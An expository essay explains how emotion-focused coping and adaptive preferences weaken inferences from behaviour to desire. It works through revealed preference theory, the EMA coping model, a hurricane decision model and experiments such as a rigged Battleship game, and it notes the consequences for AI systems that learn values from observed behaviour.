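# How coping and adaptive preferences distort what behaviour reveals about desire

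## What does behaviour reveal about desire, and what is coping?

In Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, a hungry fox jumps at grapes hanging high on a vine. He cannot reach them and walks away, saying that they are unripe and that he has no use for sour grapes. The English phrase "sour grapes" comes from this story and describes the attitude of people who belittle what they failed to get.

Someone watching the fox from across the vineyard, too far away to hear his remark, sees him jump for the grapes and then leave them on the vine. The observer can't tell from this whether he still wants them or why he gave up. He may want them as much as ever but think he will never reach them. He may have talked himself out of wanting them, or persuaded himself that this particular bunch is sour while keeping his taste for ripe ones. Or he may be thinking about something else by now.

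People do the same with jobs, money, health and one another. Psychologists use the term *emotion-focused coping* for reducing distress by changing one's own feelings, beliefs, goals or attention rather than the situation. Philosophers, many of them starting from Jon Elster's analysis of the fable, call a preference *adaptive* when a person holds it because of which options they believe are available. Both coping and adaptive preferences make it harder to infer desires from behaviour, which is now also a problem for designers of AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do.

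### Revealed preference

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer attributes to a person based on the person's choices. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea to economics in 1938. He wanted to work from observable choices alone and rid the discipline of utility, which most economists of the time thought nobody could measure. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces how his programme instead became a set of tools for estimating utility. In 1950 Houthakker showed that restrictions on observable choices could reproduce everything that the older preference-based theory implied about consumer demand. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists now fit a utility function to the choices they have observed and use it to predict choices they have not.

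Beck separates these tools from two philosophical claims often associated with them. The first is that choices are the only evidence about preferences that economists should consider. The second is that a preference simply *is* a pattern in choices, with no mental state behind it. One of Beck's arguments against the second claim applies directly to the fox. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoon will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Sam acted on both a desire and a belief, so the observer can't infer the desire without knowing the belief.

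The article *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining reveals that they would rather riot than not, which is close to a truism. It does not show that they want a change of government, because they may have judged that staying out of it was dangerous.

Defenders of revealed preference reply that the options should be described as the chooser sees them. Sam then chose "a spoonful of what looks like avocado", and the choice reveals an ordinary taste. This reply works, but the observer now has to know what Sam believed in order to know which choice Sam made.

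Inferring that the fox does not want the grapes because he left them therefore takes several assumptions. The observer has to know what the fox's options were. A careful economist would conclude nothing about his desires from the fable, since the grapes were out of reach and he did not choose against them. But an observer who thinks the fox could have had the grapes may wrongly conclude that he did not want them. The observer also has to know what the fox believed, because a fox who wrongly thinks the grapes are out of reach will leave them even if he wants them.

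The fox's desires also have to stay the same over time, so that this afternoon's behaviour is evidence about tomorrow's. Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She has not changed her mind about coffee, but an observer who doesn't know about the meeting might well think she has. Finally, the choice has to follow from the fox's desires and beliefs, not from habit, exhaustion or inattention.

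These assumptions often hold well enough in a supermarket, where shoppers can see what is on the shelf, know roughly what is in the packets, and want much the same things from one day to the next. The assumptions are weakest when a person badly wants something and cannot have it.

### Utility, belief and one small calculation

Decision theorists have a standard way of writing down how desire and belief combine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lays out. A *utility* is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes they prefer. A *subjective probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly they believe that something is or will be the case. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

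EU(act) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

An agent who fits the theory picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the fox gives the grapes a utility of 10 and walking away a utility of 0, and the effort of another jump subtracts 2 whether or not it succeeds. If he thinks he has an even chance of reaching the grapes, the expected utility of jumping is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so he jumps. We can now change one number at a time.

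| The fox | Utility of grapes | Believed chance of success | Expected utility of jumping | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | Jumps |
| Discouraged | 10 | 0.1 | −1 | Walks away |
| No longer keen | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Walks away |

The discouraged fox still wants the grapes but has lost confidence that he can reach them, while the third fox is still confident but has lost his desire for them. Both behave the same way, so even an observer who knows the exact disutility of a jump can infer only that the believed chance of success multiplied by the utility of the grapes is no more than 2. Infinitely many combinations of belief and desire meet that condition.

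In principle, more observation would help a great deal. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms (for instance, that they can compare any two acts and that their rankings never run in a circle), then exactly one probability function fits those preferences, together with a utility function that is fixed apart from the choice of zero point and unit. This means that belief and desire can both be inferred from the same data. But the theorem requires a complete ranking of acts at one moment, including bets that nobody has ever offered. It also requires people to obey the axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory. A fox who leaves one vine on one afternoon has supplied almost none of this ranking. If his utilities and probabilities shift while the observer is still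 collecting data, even a long record may mix choices that reflect different desires and beliefs.

### Appraisal

The closest work on why preferences shift comes from psychologists who study emotion. Their central idea is *appraisal*, a person's evaluation of a situation against their goals. Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed the approach in the 1960s to explain why the same event can leave one person frightened, another angry and a third unmoved. *Appraisal theories of emotion*, by Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, lists the variables on which most appraisal theorists agree: whether the event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or obstructs them, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and how much control the person has. Their example is a woman whose neighbour keeps her awake. She wants to sleep, she holds the neighbour responsible, and she does not know whether she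 can do anything about it. If any of these changed, her emotion should change too. Appraisal is often fast and unconscious, and the resulting emotion alters what she does and notices, which alters her next appraisal.

Broad evidence links appraisals to emotions. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies and found that 75 per cent of the links earlier theorists had proposed were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. That is respectable for psychology, but a correlation of that size means that one appraisal accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in an emotion. Correlations also cannot show whether the appraisal or the emotion comes first, and appraisal theorists expect each to influence the other.

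Smith and Lazarus's *Emotion and Adaptation* describes an appraisal as the product of a person's motives and beliefs together with the demands, constraints and resources of the environment. Motives and beliefs correspond roughly to the decision theorist's utilities and probabilities. If a painful appraisal depends on wanting something, on believing it out of reach, and on its actually being out of reach, then a person in distress, like the fox, has more than one thing they could try to change.

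### Two kinds of coping

Lazarus and his colleague Susan Folkman built their theory of stress on this observation. In their account, a person judges what is at stake (*primary appraisal*) and what, if anything, can be done about it (*secondary appraisal*). Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986), in *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter*, define coping as a person's constantly changing efforts, in thought and action, to manage demands that seem to tax or exceed their resources. They count an effort as coping whether or not it succeeds, and they don't assume in advance that any kind of coping is good or bad. *Problem-focused coping* reduces distress by acting on the situation that causes it, while *emotion-focused coping* does so by acting on the person.

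Finkel, Fougea and Le Roux (2025), in *An Automata-Based Method to Formalize Psychological Theories*, turn the distinction into a small formal model of a man who feels safe only with at least 1,000 euros in the bank. The world has two states, enough money and too little. A separate function represents what the man cares about, assigning 1 to states he can live with and 0 to states that cause him stress. At first, enough money gets 1 and too little gets 0. When thieves empty his account, he can cope in two ways. He can save, which may return the world to the state with enough money and leaves the function unchanged. Or he can try to think that money is not so important, which leaves the account empty but may replace the function with one that assigns 1 to both states. If either works, the stress stops. In the second case he has also lost a reason to save, and an observer who starts watching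 then will see a man who does not much mind being broke.

Folkman and Lazarus (1980) found that middle-aged men and women tended to use problem-focused coping in situations they judged changeable and emotion-focused coping in situations they judged unchangeable. Because emotion-focused coping is most common when a person's options have closed, an observer can't treat its effects on behaviour as random error.

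The same study found both kinds of coping in more than 98 per cent of stressful episodes. That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because people were choosing from a list of 68 strategies and could easily tick at least one of each kind. The data are also self-reports, and someone who has convinced himself that what he couldn't have wasn't worth wanting is badly placed to report that he did so. Still, we shouldn't expect people to divide into those who solve problems and those who adjust to them. Folkman and colleagues assume that coping always involves several thoughts and acts, some aimed at the problem and some at the distress.

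The boundary between problem-focused and emotion-focused coping is also blurred. In *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, which presents a computational model of coping called EMA, Gratch and Marsella point out that a person can form an intention to fix a problem, feel better for having formed it, and never act. This is nominally problem-focused coping, but it has changed only the person's state of mind.

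Much emotion-focused coping leaves desires unchanged. Someone who misses out on a job may accept a friend's sympathy, pray, or complain, and then apply for the next opening because they want that kind of work as much as ever. Psychologists count all three responses to the disappointment as emotion-focused coping, and none of them need mislead an observer about what the person wants.

Other strategies on the list that Gratch and Marsella adapt from earlier psychologists can make behaviour a poor guide to desire, because they change a person's beliefs, goals, intentions or attention. A person in denial has changed a belief. A person who admits defeat and stops trying has dropped an intention but may still have the wish. Daydreaming, sleeping and keeping busy draw attention away from the loss. People also discount threats and abandon goals they once cherished.

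### Machines that learn from behaviour

*Value learning* means building AI systems that learn what people want instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. The motive is that nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, and a capable system that pursues an incomplete list may harm whatever the list leaves out. One well-known method is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and the system learns how to collect as much reward as possible. In IRL, the system receives a record of somebody's behaviour and a description of the setting, including the available actions and where they lead, and searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Because people make mistakes, designers often assume only that better actions are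 more likely. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably they pick the best one.

This resembles how economists fit a utility function to past purchases, and it needs the same assumptions. The description of the setting specifies the person's options. In the simplest systems it also specifies the person's beliefs, because the designers assume the person knows how the setting works. Using one reward function for the whole record assumes that desires don't change, and the formula with β links choices to desires. Suppose the description gives the fox an even chance of reaching the grapes, but the fox thinks his chance is one in ten. The system has no place to record his pessimism, so it will tend to account for his departure by assigning a lower reward to grapes. Researchers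 have built versions of IRL that relax one assumption or another, but the data then determine less. Gratch and Marsella list systems that learn from observation among those that have to interpret people's beliefs, motives and intentions correctly, and that could benefit from a model of how emotion distorts perception and inference.

### Three questions about one person

"What does this person want?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ when the person is coping. For example, a pianist injures his hand, gives up performing and becomes a teacher. Ten years later he says he doesn't want to be on stage, and he turns down invitations to concerts.

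If his desires have fully adjusted, he now wants to teach, and his behaviour shows it. But if he still longs to perform and avoids concerts because they are painful, he behaves in much the same way.

We can ask what he would want if performing were possible again, say because a surgeon could restore his hand. This is a different question from what he wanted before the injury. His *original desire*, the one he had before coping changed it, was to perform. His *adapted desire* is to teach. Neither label implies that the desire is his true one. With a working hand he might return to the stage, or he might find that he has come to like teaching more, for reasons unrelated to the injury.

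We can also ask what would be good for him. Perhaps touring was making him miserable and he is better off since the injury, or perhaps he has settled for much less than he could have had. His choices since the accident are some evidence of what he wants now, if the assumptions behind revealed preference hold. They are little evidence of what he would do if his hand healed, because he made them all with an injured hand. To infer what is good for him from any of his desires, we also need a view about when satisfying a desire benefits the person who has it.

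## How does a model of coping change what a person believes, wants and intends?

A psychologist can write that the pianist "came to terms with" his injury without saying whether his beliefs, desires or plans changed, but a programmer simulating him has to specify which of these changed and by how much. EMA ("Emotion and Adaptation") is a computer model of Lazarus's theory of appraisal and coping that specifies these changes. Gratch and Marsella described it in 2004, and Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, described a revised version with more coping strategies.

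Gratch and Marsella built EMA to control virtual people in training simulations. In one, a trainee officer has to take charge after an army unit collides with a civilian car and badly injures a boy. Software controls the sergeant, the medic and the boy's mother, and their distress has to look realistic to a soldier. Gratch and Marsella note that when the aim is realistic behaviour, the underlying methods need only be plausible in their effects on that behaviour. A convincing virtual sergeant is therefore weak evidence about how real minds work. EMA is useful here mainly because it gives "giving up", "looking away" and "caring less" exact and distinct meanings.

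### What the simulated person takes to be true

EMA starts from a data structure that Marsella and Gratch call the *causal interpretation*. It contains everything the simulated person, or *agent*, currently has in mind about a situation's past, present and possible future. It lists states of the world and the actions that could bring them about or prevent them. The agent attaches a utility to each state it cares about, a probability to each state that may come about, and an intention to each goal or action it has committed to.

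The causal interpretation is subjective. In one of Gratch and Marsella's examples, an oncologist called Dr Tom is treating Jimmy, an eleven-year-old with inoperable cancer. Jimmy is in severe pain, and only large doses of morphine would help. Dr Tom thinks that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death, and the causal interpretation includes this belief even though some studies contradict it.

The example also shows why EMA needs intentions as well as utilities. Dr Tom agrees to relieve Jimmy's pain, finds that only morphine will do it, and so intends to give it. But he also gives hastening death a utility of −100, the lowest on the scale, so he ends up hoping that Jimmy's mother will refuse permission and that his own plan will fail. The fox in the first section had only a utility and a probability, and he did whatever their product favoured. In EMA an intention is a separate commitment, which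 keeps the program searching for ways to reach a goal until something removes the intention.

### From appraisal to emotion

The program appraises the causal interpretation continuously and without deliberation. A set of detectors measure how desirable, likely and unexpected each outcome is, and identify who is responsible for it. Two more appraisal variables largely determine how the agent will cope. *Controllability* is whether the agent has an action that could change the outcome, and *changeability* is whether the outcome could change without the agent doing anything.

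Combinations of these values correspond to emotions. A good outcome produces hope if it is uncertain and joy if it is certain, while a bad outcome produces fear or sadness. The agent feels anger if someone else is to blame for the bad outcome, and guilt if the agent has harmed someone else. In the 2004 version, the strength of an emotion is the desirability of the outcome multiplied by its likelihood.

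The work on EMA illustrates this with Maria, who is playing a game. She gives winning a utility of 20 and puts her chance of winning at 30 per cent, so she both hopes to win and fears losing. Under the 2004 rules, her hope is 20 × 0.3 = 6. Her fear depends on her chance of losing, so it is 20 × 0.7 = 14.

An agent with many concerns will have many emotions at once, so EMA has to choose one to act on. Whenever the program runs an operation, such as updating a belief or interpreting a question, it activates the emotions attached to what it has just processed. It adjusts their strength for the agent's mood, which is a running total of the agent's current emotions of each type. It then copes with the strongest emotion, which for Maria is fear.

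### What coping can change

Gratch and Marsella describe coping as the inverse of appraisal. The program traces the emotion back to the beliefs, utilities and intentions that produced it and changes one of them. Marsella and Gratch sort the strategies by which of these they change. Seven of the twelve work on the agent's own mind or put action off:

| What it alters | Strategy | The change | When EMA favours it |
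|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Suppressing information | The agent stops monitoring the worrying fact | The fact is unambiguous, or control is low |
| Belief | Wishful thinking | A good outcome comes to seem more likely, or a bad one less | Control is low |
| Belief | Shifting responsibility | Blame moves to someone else who played a part in the event | Control is low |
| Desire | Distancing | A desired but threatened outcome loses utility | Control is low |
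| Desire | Silver lining | A good side effect of a bad event gains utility | Control is low |
| Intention | Resignation | The agent drops its intention to reach a goal it still desires | Control is low |
| Intention | Procrastination | The agent puts the intention off | Control is low or moderate, and changeability is high |

The remaining five are seeking information, planning, getting someone else to act, making amends, and avoidance (getting out of the way of a threat without dealing with it). In EMA, planning, acting and seeking information take priority when control is high, and waiting takes priority when the situation may well change by itself. When control and changeability are both low, emotion-focused strategies take priority. Similarly, the middle-aged adults in Folkman and Lazarus's study turned to emotion-focused strategies when they judged that nothing could be changed.

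After the agent copes, the program appraises the changed situation and the cycle repeats. Marsella and Gratch trace several rounds of this cycle in an incident they filmed by chance. A pigeon flew in through a window during a recording session, and within 2.6 seconds an actor holding an umbrella had flinched, backed away, prepared to hit the bird, and then become concerned for it. In their simulation, the noise surprises the agent, and she copes by looking for its source. She sees the bird and infers that it may attack. It is too close to hit, so her control is low, and she feels fear and retreats. Retreating gives her room to swing the umbrella, so her control rises, her fear turns into anger, and she starts planning to hit the bird. When the bird gets caught in another actor's hair, it is no longer a threat, and she decides to help it.

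Marsella and Gratch offer this as an illustration, and they chose the agent's beliefs, goals and reaction times to suit the video. Even so, the simulated actor responds to the bird's injury with anger, but the real actor seems to have felt sorry for the bird.

### Three ways to make Maria less afraid

Maria is losing and can do little about it, so EMA may apply distancing, wishful thinking or resignation. Distancing lowers the utility of winning and wishful thinking lowers the believed probability of losing, each by a fixed percentage, say 25%.

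| | Utility of winning | Believed chance of winning | Intends to win? | Fear | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 0.30 | Yes | 14 | 6 |
| After distancing | 15 | 0.30 | Yes | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| After wishful thinking | 20 | 0.475 | Yes | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| After resignation | 20 | 0.30 | No | 14 | 6 |

Distancing and wishful thinking reduce her fear equally, because fear is the product of two factors and each strategy cuts one of them by a quarter. But distancing lowers her hope, while wishful thinking raises it. If losing counts as zero, her hope equals the expected utility of playing on, before subtracting effort. Suppose the effort of playing on lowers her utility by 5. Playing on is just worth it at first, because her initial hope is 6. Distancing makes her stop, and wishful thinking makes her keener to continue.

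With resignation, Maria stops trying to win, but the numbers for how much she wants to win and how likely she thinks she is to lose stay the same. Gratch and Marsella use attention to explain why she feels better anyway. Once she drops the intention, the program stops searching for ways to win, so it processes the thought of winning less often and activates the attached fear less often. If someone asks her about the score, the fear returns at full strength.

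A second round of wishful thinking lowers Maria's believed chance of losing to about 39 per cent. Her hope (about 12) is now stronger than her fear (about 8), so the program no longer has a fear in focus to cope with. Distancing, by contrast, reduces hope and fear by the same proportion. Fear therefore stays stronger, and the program can keep lowering the utility of winning until the fear is too weak to trigger coping. After five rounds of distancing, winning is worth less than 5 to her.

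### Why this departs from decision theory

In decision theory, how much Maria wants to win and how likely she thinks she is to win are separate inputs. Falling behind should lower her estimate of her chances without making her want to win any less, and wanting to win should not raise that estimate.

In EMA, the believed chance of an outcome and its utility can each alter the other. A low chance of winning causes fear, and distancing relieves the fear by reducing the utility of winning. A high utility makes the fear stronger, and wishful thinking relieves it by raising the believed chance. As a result, people come to want unlikely things less and to see the things they want as more likely. EMA's designers later tested these predictions on people playing a board game for money.

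Maria may still maximise expected utility at any one moment. Someone who knew that her numbers were now 15 and 0.3 could correctly predict whether she would play on. But the way her numbers changed departs from the usual standards of rationality, under which a person revises a probability only in response to evidence. Nothing has happened on the board to justify Maria's new optimism, and she has learned nothing about winning that would make it less worth having.

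Gratch and Marsella accept that this is unorthodox, and describe coping as an alternative, psychologically motivated set of rules for updating subjective probabilities and utilities. They also mention the philosopher Alfred Mele's suggestion that wishful thinking may be more rational than it looks, because it takes account of social consequences that the standard calculation omits. That might justify wishful thinking in some cases, such as when a player's gloom would spoil the evening for everyone, but it would not make Maria's estimate of her chances any more accurate.

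### Where the two kinds of coping run together

Marsella and Gratch sort coping strategies by what they alter, rather than by whether they are problem-focused or emotion-focused. They argue that defining each strategy precisely exposes ambiguities in that older division. One example is the intention that comforts a person but never leads to action. Another is the agent's response to the pigeon. She backs away to escape, without trying to solve anything, and this happens to put her at the right distance to use the umbrella.

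Emotion-focused coping can also affect other people. Once Jimmy's mother has approved the morphine, Dr Tom thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will hasten the boy's death. He can make himself feel better in several ways. He can change a belief, by telling himself that morphine does not always hasten death. He can change a desire, by attaching more importance to the relief of pain until the benefit outweighs the harm. Or he can change an intention, by accepting that he cannot prevent an early death and no longer trying to. Each of these forms of emotion-focused coping makes him more willing to give the drug.

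### What EMA leaves open

EMA's rules separate planning from emotion-focused coping, but they don't determine which emotion-focused strategy an agent will use. Low control favours distancing, wishful thinking and resignation alike, so the program picks one at random. Yet the strategy Maria uses determines whether she quits the game or plays with new enthusiasm. An agent can also combine strategies, as long as the changes they make don't contradict each other.

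The model also has no principled limit on how much coping can change a belief. Gratch and Marsella recognised that an agent "shouldn't be free to simply wish away important goals or beliefs". Their program therefore makes small changes within a set range, and repeats them only if nothing the agent observes conflicts with them. If later observations contradict a change, the program reverses it. This prevents large changes in a single step, but the step size and range are choices made by whoever configures the program, not findings from psychology. Gratch and Marsella also point out that one coping strategy can protect another. Someone who has adopted a comforting belief may avoid people who would challenge it and seek out people who share it, which makes the belief less likely to be corrected.

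It is also unclear whether a lowered utility recovers. Losing the game can correct Maria's wishful thinking, but it is harder to see what observation could correct her weaker desire to win, since no fact about the board shows that winning is worth 20 rather than 15. If her luck turns, control rises, which removes the trigger for distancing. This only stops the utility from falling further, because EMA has no rule that returns it to 20. Whether Maria wants to win her next game as much as she once did depends on what the programmer carries over from this one.

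### Coping as a decision with a price

In *A Computational Model of Coping and Decision Making in High-stress, Uncertain Situations*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2022) criticise EMA for placing too few constraints on when and how much beliefs can change. Their model treats coping as a choice with benefits and drawbacks. They apply it to people in the path of a hurricane, who have several days to decide whether to leave and do not know how bad the storm will be.

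The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard way to represent someone who has to act repeatedly without seeing the true state of the world. The agent has a probability for each possible state, revises these probabilities after each new observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, counting what may follow later. The reward of a state is a weighted sum:

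R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here each f is a feature of the situation, such as the depth of flooding or the cost of a hotel, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters to the agent. The agent can be uncertain about the weights too, since people do not know exactly how much they would mind living in a flooded house.

In most systems of this kind, the designer fixes the weights and the agent can act only on the world. Yongsatianchot and Marsella add actions that change the agent's own weights or its beliefs about the storm. A person who has decided to stay can feel better about it by expecting a shallower flood, minding floods less, or minding the cost of evacuation more.

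Each such change has a price, which depends on how far the new probabilities are from the old. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P is the old probability of each possibility, Q is the new one, and the sum runs over all possibilities. The agent changes its beliefs only if doing so makes its chosen course look better by more than D.

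Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a flood and would like to believe it is 25 per cent. The model's penalty for this change in belief is about 0.14, using natural logarithms. A neighbour who is 95 per cent sure of a flood and also wants to halve the figure faces a penalty of about 0.54, nearly four times as large. Anyone who thinks a flood is possible would face an infinite penalty for ruling it out completely. Strong evidence therefore discourages wishful thinking in the model. Yongsatianchot and Marsella suggest that confidently worded warnings from trusted sources might make it harder for people to play down the threat of a hurricane, though they add that a confident forecast that turns out wrong would reduce trust in the forecasters.

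This improves on EMA by giving the agent a reason to prefer one change of mind to another and by limiting how far it can go. But the model doesn't settle how much distortion the agent will accept for a given gain in comfort. Yongsatianchot and Marsella allow the penalty for distortion to have its own weight. For their predictions, they assume the penalty is low enough for people to cope, on the grounds that hurricane forecasts are uncertain.

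Two parts of the model were tested. The first test used 1,226 survey responses from people in the areas hit by two hurricanes in 2018. Respondents' reported expectations about safety, floods, power cuts and expenses correctly classified about 91 per cent of them as having stayed or left. Guessing "stayed" for everyone would have been right for 85 per cent in one storm and 81 per cent in the other. However, the respondents answered after landfall. If people adjust their beliefs to suit their decisions, as the model implies, the decision to stay or leave may have shaped some of the expectations they reported.

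The experiments dealt with that problem more directly. In the first, Florida residents followed an imaginary hurricane through five days of bulletins and decided each day whether to leave. Compared with those who left, those who stayed came to place less importance on avoiding floods and power cuts and more on avoiding the expense of evacuation. The differences were small, about 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of the importance of safety hardly changed, perhaps because most people had rated it near the maximum from the start. Those who stayed also expected a milder storm, but that expectation may have been why they stayed.

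In the second experiment, 166 people read two almost identical bulletins and gave their estimates after each. After the second bulletin, some also had to say whether they would stay or leave. Those who chose to stay then lowered their estimate of a life-threatening event by about 10 percentage points more than people who made no decision. This is better evidence that deciding changes beliefs, because it takes account of what each person believed beforehand. But those who chose to leave also lowered their estimates, by about 6 points more than people who made no decision. Yongsatianchot and Marsella had made no prediction for this group, and they suggest that people who have dealt with a threat may still want to feel better about it. The model is consistent with that result, but it would have been just as consistent with no change. No one was in danger, so we can't tell from the experiment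 how much people distort their beliefs when their own house is at risk.

### Coping as a change of state

Finkel and colleagues also treat a change of desire as an action, but their model uses *finite automata* instead of quantities. A finite automaton is a set of states connected by labelled arrows. Separate automata represent the environment, the person's appraisals, the choice of a coping strategy, and what the person cares about. An arrow in one automaton can require a matching arrow in another, so a single coping action may change the environment, the person, or both.

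When the man in the example loses his savings, the model registers stress and generates a possible strategy. If he judges the strategy good, he carries it out. Otherwise, he returns to appraising his situation and may consider another. One strategy, "trying to think money is not so important", acts on the automaton that represents what he cares about, and it may fail.

The model specifies which sequences of events are possible, but not which are likely. It leaves the choice of strategy as open as EMA does. Finkel and colleagues trace this gap to the original theory. As far as they know, Lazarus and Folkman's book does not explain how people get from evaluating their options to acting on one, and they note that any theory of decision-making could be used to explain this step.

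Because the model is simple, one of its assumptions is easy to see. An arrow leads from minding about the money to not minding, but none leads back, so once the man has stopped caring, neither saving nor any other action in the example can make him care again. He will also never save again, because he copes only when he is under stress, and an empty account no longer causes him any. Finkel and colleagues included only the arrows that one man's description of himself required, and he did not mention coming to care again. They did not set out to show that lost desires are lost for good.

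The three models would therefore give different results for the pianist if a surgeon repaired his hand. If he followed the pattern of the automata example, he would keep turning down concerts, because nothing could revive his wish to perform. In EMA, his sense of control would return and the distancing would stop, but his desire would stay at the level it had reached. In Yongsatianchot and Marsella's model, he could come to want to perform again, but changing his desire would carry a penalty. People in that model adjust their desires to suit what they have decided to do, so he would have no reason to accept the penalty as long as he has decided to teach.

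## Do people under threat change what they want, believe and attend to?

If EMA describes people correctly, a player who is losing a game should care less about winning, stop trying, or overrate their chances. In 2009 EMA's designers tested these predictions with Battleship, a board game in which two players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at squares to sink each other's fleet.

Experiments on coping may ask people to rate how desirable an outcome is, to forecast how happy it would make them, or to make a choice that costs them money if they get it wrong. These measures can disagree. For example, a losing player who rates winning as unimportant might still pay for a rematch. Most of the evidence that threat changes desires comes from ratings and forecasts, but researchers studying beliefs have also paid people to be accurate.

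### A rigged game of Battleship

EMA's designers and two colleagues recruited 107 people in Los Angeles and seated each opposite someone secretly working for the experimenters. A hidden camera showed this opponent the player's moves, and the opponent controlled the hits and misses so that 53 players won and 54 lost. The researchers told some players that they could win up to $10 on top of their pay, and others that they could lose up to $10 of it. This framing had almost no effect, so the researchers combined the two groups. Everyone received the full $30.

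Players filled in the same questionnaire before the game, after one side had lost three of its four ships, and at the end. They used scales from 0 to 100 to rate their emotions, how much winning was worth to them, how likely they were to win, how much control they had and how hard they were trying. The researchers discarded six sessions because of incomplete questionnaires or mistakes in the procedure, which left 101 players, 48 of whom lost. The rigging changed players' expectations as intended. At the start, players put their chance of winning at 55 per cent on average. Once the game had turned, losing players put it at 27 per cent and winning players at 76.

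| Form of coping | EMA's prediction for losing players | What losing players reported | What winning players reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Winning becomes worth less to them | Winning was worth less | Winning was worth more |
| Resignation | They try less hard | Less effort (marginal result) | More effort (marginal result) |
| Wishful thinking | The more they want to win, the more they overrate their chances | No such link (r = −0.23, p = 0.11) | A clear link (r = 0.46, p < 0.001) |

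The ratings of how much winning was worth support distancing. The two groups' ratings diverged over time by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.003, meaning a divergence this large would turn up about three times in a thousand if winning and losing made no difference). The prize had not changed, so the course of the game must have affected the ratings. But no group played an even game for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from losers valuing the prize less and how much from winners valuing it more.

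The evidence for resignation is weaker. The result was statistically marginal (p = 0.08), and it rests on players' own reports of how hard they were trying. Also, according to decision theory, a player whose chances have halved should try less even if they want to win as much as ever, so the drop in effort need not involve coping.

The results did not support EMA's prediction of wishful thinking. Losing players who had badly wanted to win were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about their chances than the others. The researchers suggest that the evidence of defeat may have been too clear to deny, or that people deceive themselves only about things that matter more to them than a board game. Keen players did overrate their chances when they were winning, which EMA had not predicted, because in EMA wishful thinking is a response to negative emotions. But this is a correlation between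 two ratings by the same people, and an optimistic temperament could have raised both.

### Did the keenest players really cool the most?

EMA also predicts that the people who want something most will lose the most desire for it, because distancing cuts utility by a fixed percentage. A 25% cut takes 20 points off a desire of 80 but only 5 off a desire of 20. To test this, the researchers compared the third of players in each condition who had valued winning most at the start with the third who had valued it least. Among the losers, desire to win fell most in those who had valued it most, while all of the increase among the winners came from those who had valued it least.

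Regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern without any coping. A rating on a 100-point scale is partly noise, so if researchers select people with high ratings, many of them will just have happened to rate high that day. Suppose that the first ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, that half of their variance is noise, and that we can ignore the ends of the scale. The third of people with the highest first ratings would average about 82 the first time and about 71 the second, even if nobody's desire had changed. The average for the lowest third would rise by the same amount.

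The winning players are a partial control for this. The researchers picked the keenest winners by the same rule, so noise should have lowered their later ratings about as much. If the keenest losers' ratings fell further, losing must have contributed to the drop. The researchers report that keen players disengaged when losing and did not become more engaged when winning, but they did not formally test the difference between the two groups. Such a test would have had little power anyway, with about 16 losers and 18 winners in each third.

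Noise should also have pushed up the later ratings of the least keen players. That could hide real distancing among the losers in that group and exaggerate the enthusiasm of the winners. The overall comparison between losers and winners avoids this problem because it does not group players by their first rating. The study is therefore fair evidence that losing makes players rate winning as less valuable than they would if they were ahead, but poor evidence that the keenest players distance themselves the most.

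### Liking what is likely

EMA's distancing rule can only lower the value of a goal, so it does not explain why winning players became keener. An older psychological theory, which McGuire and McGuire proposed in 1991, does explain it. In their theory, people adjust how desirable they find an event to match how likely it is. A good outcome seems less good as it becomes less likely ("sour grapes"), and a bad outcome seems less bad as it becomes more likely ("sweet lemon").

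The McGuires' own experiments did not support this. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, suspected that the events in those experiments, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches, had mattered too little to the people judging them. So in the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they asked 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university how desirable it would be for Al Gore to win and for George W. Bush to win. Each survey began with one of five invented expert forecasts, which ranged from a comfortable win for Gore to a comfortable win for Bush.

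Republicans rated a Bush presidency as less desirable when the forecast was bad for him, and Democrats did the same for a Gore presidency. Republicans also rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when he seemed likely to win, while Democrats' ratings of a Bush presidency rose only slightly. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

The forecasts were a flawed test because they also showed people what other voters thought, and people tend to follow a majority. In their second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a very large or very small increase or decrease in tuition fees. Students rated a large increase or decrease as more desirable when it was more likely, but likelihood did not affect their ratings of small changes. If students had simply inferred that a likely increase must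 be necessary, their ratings of small increases should have changed too.

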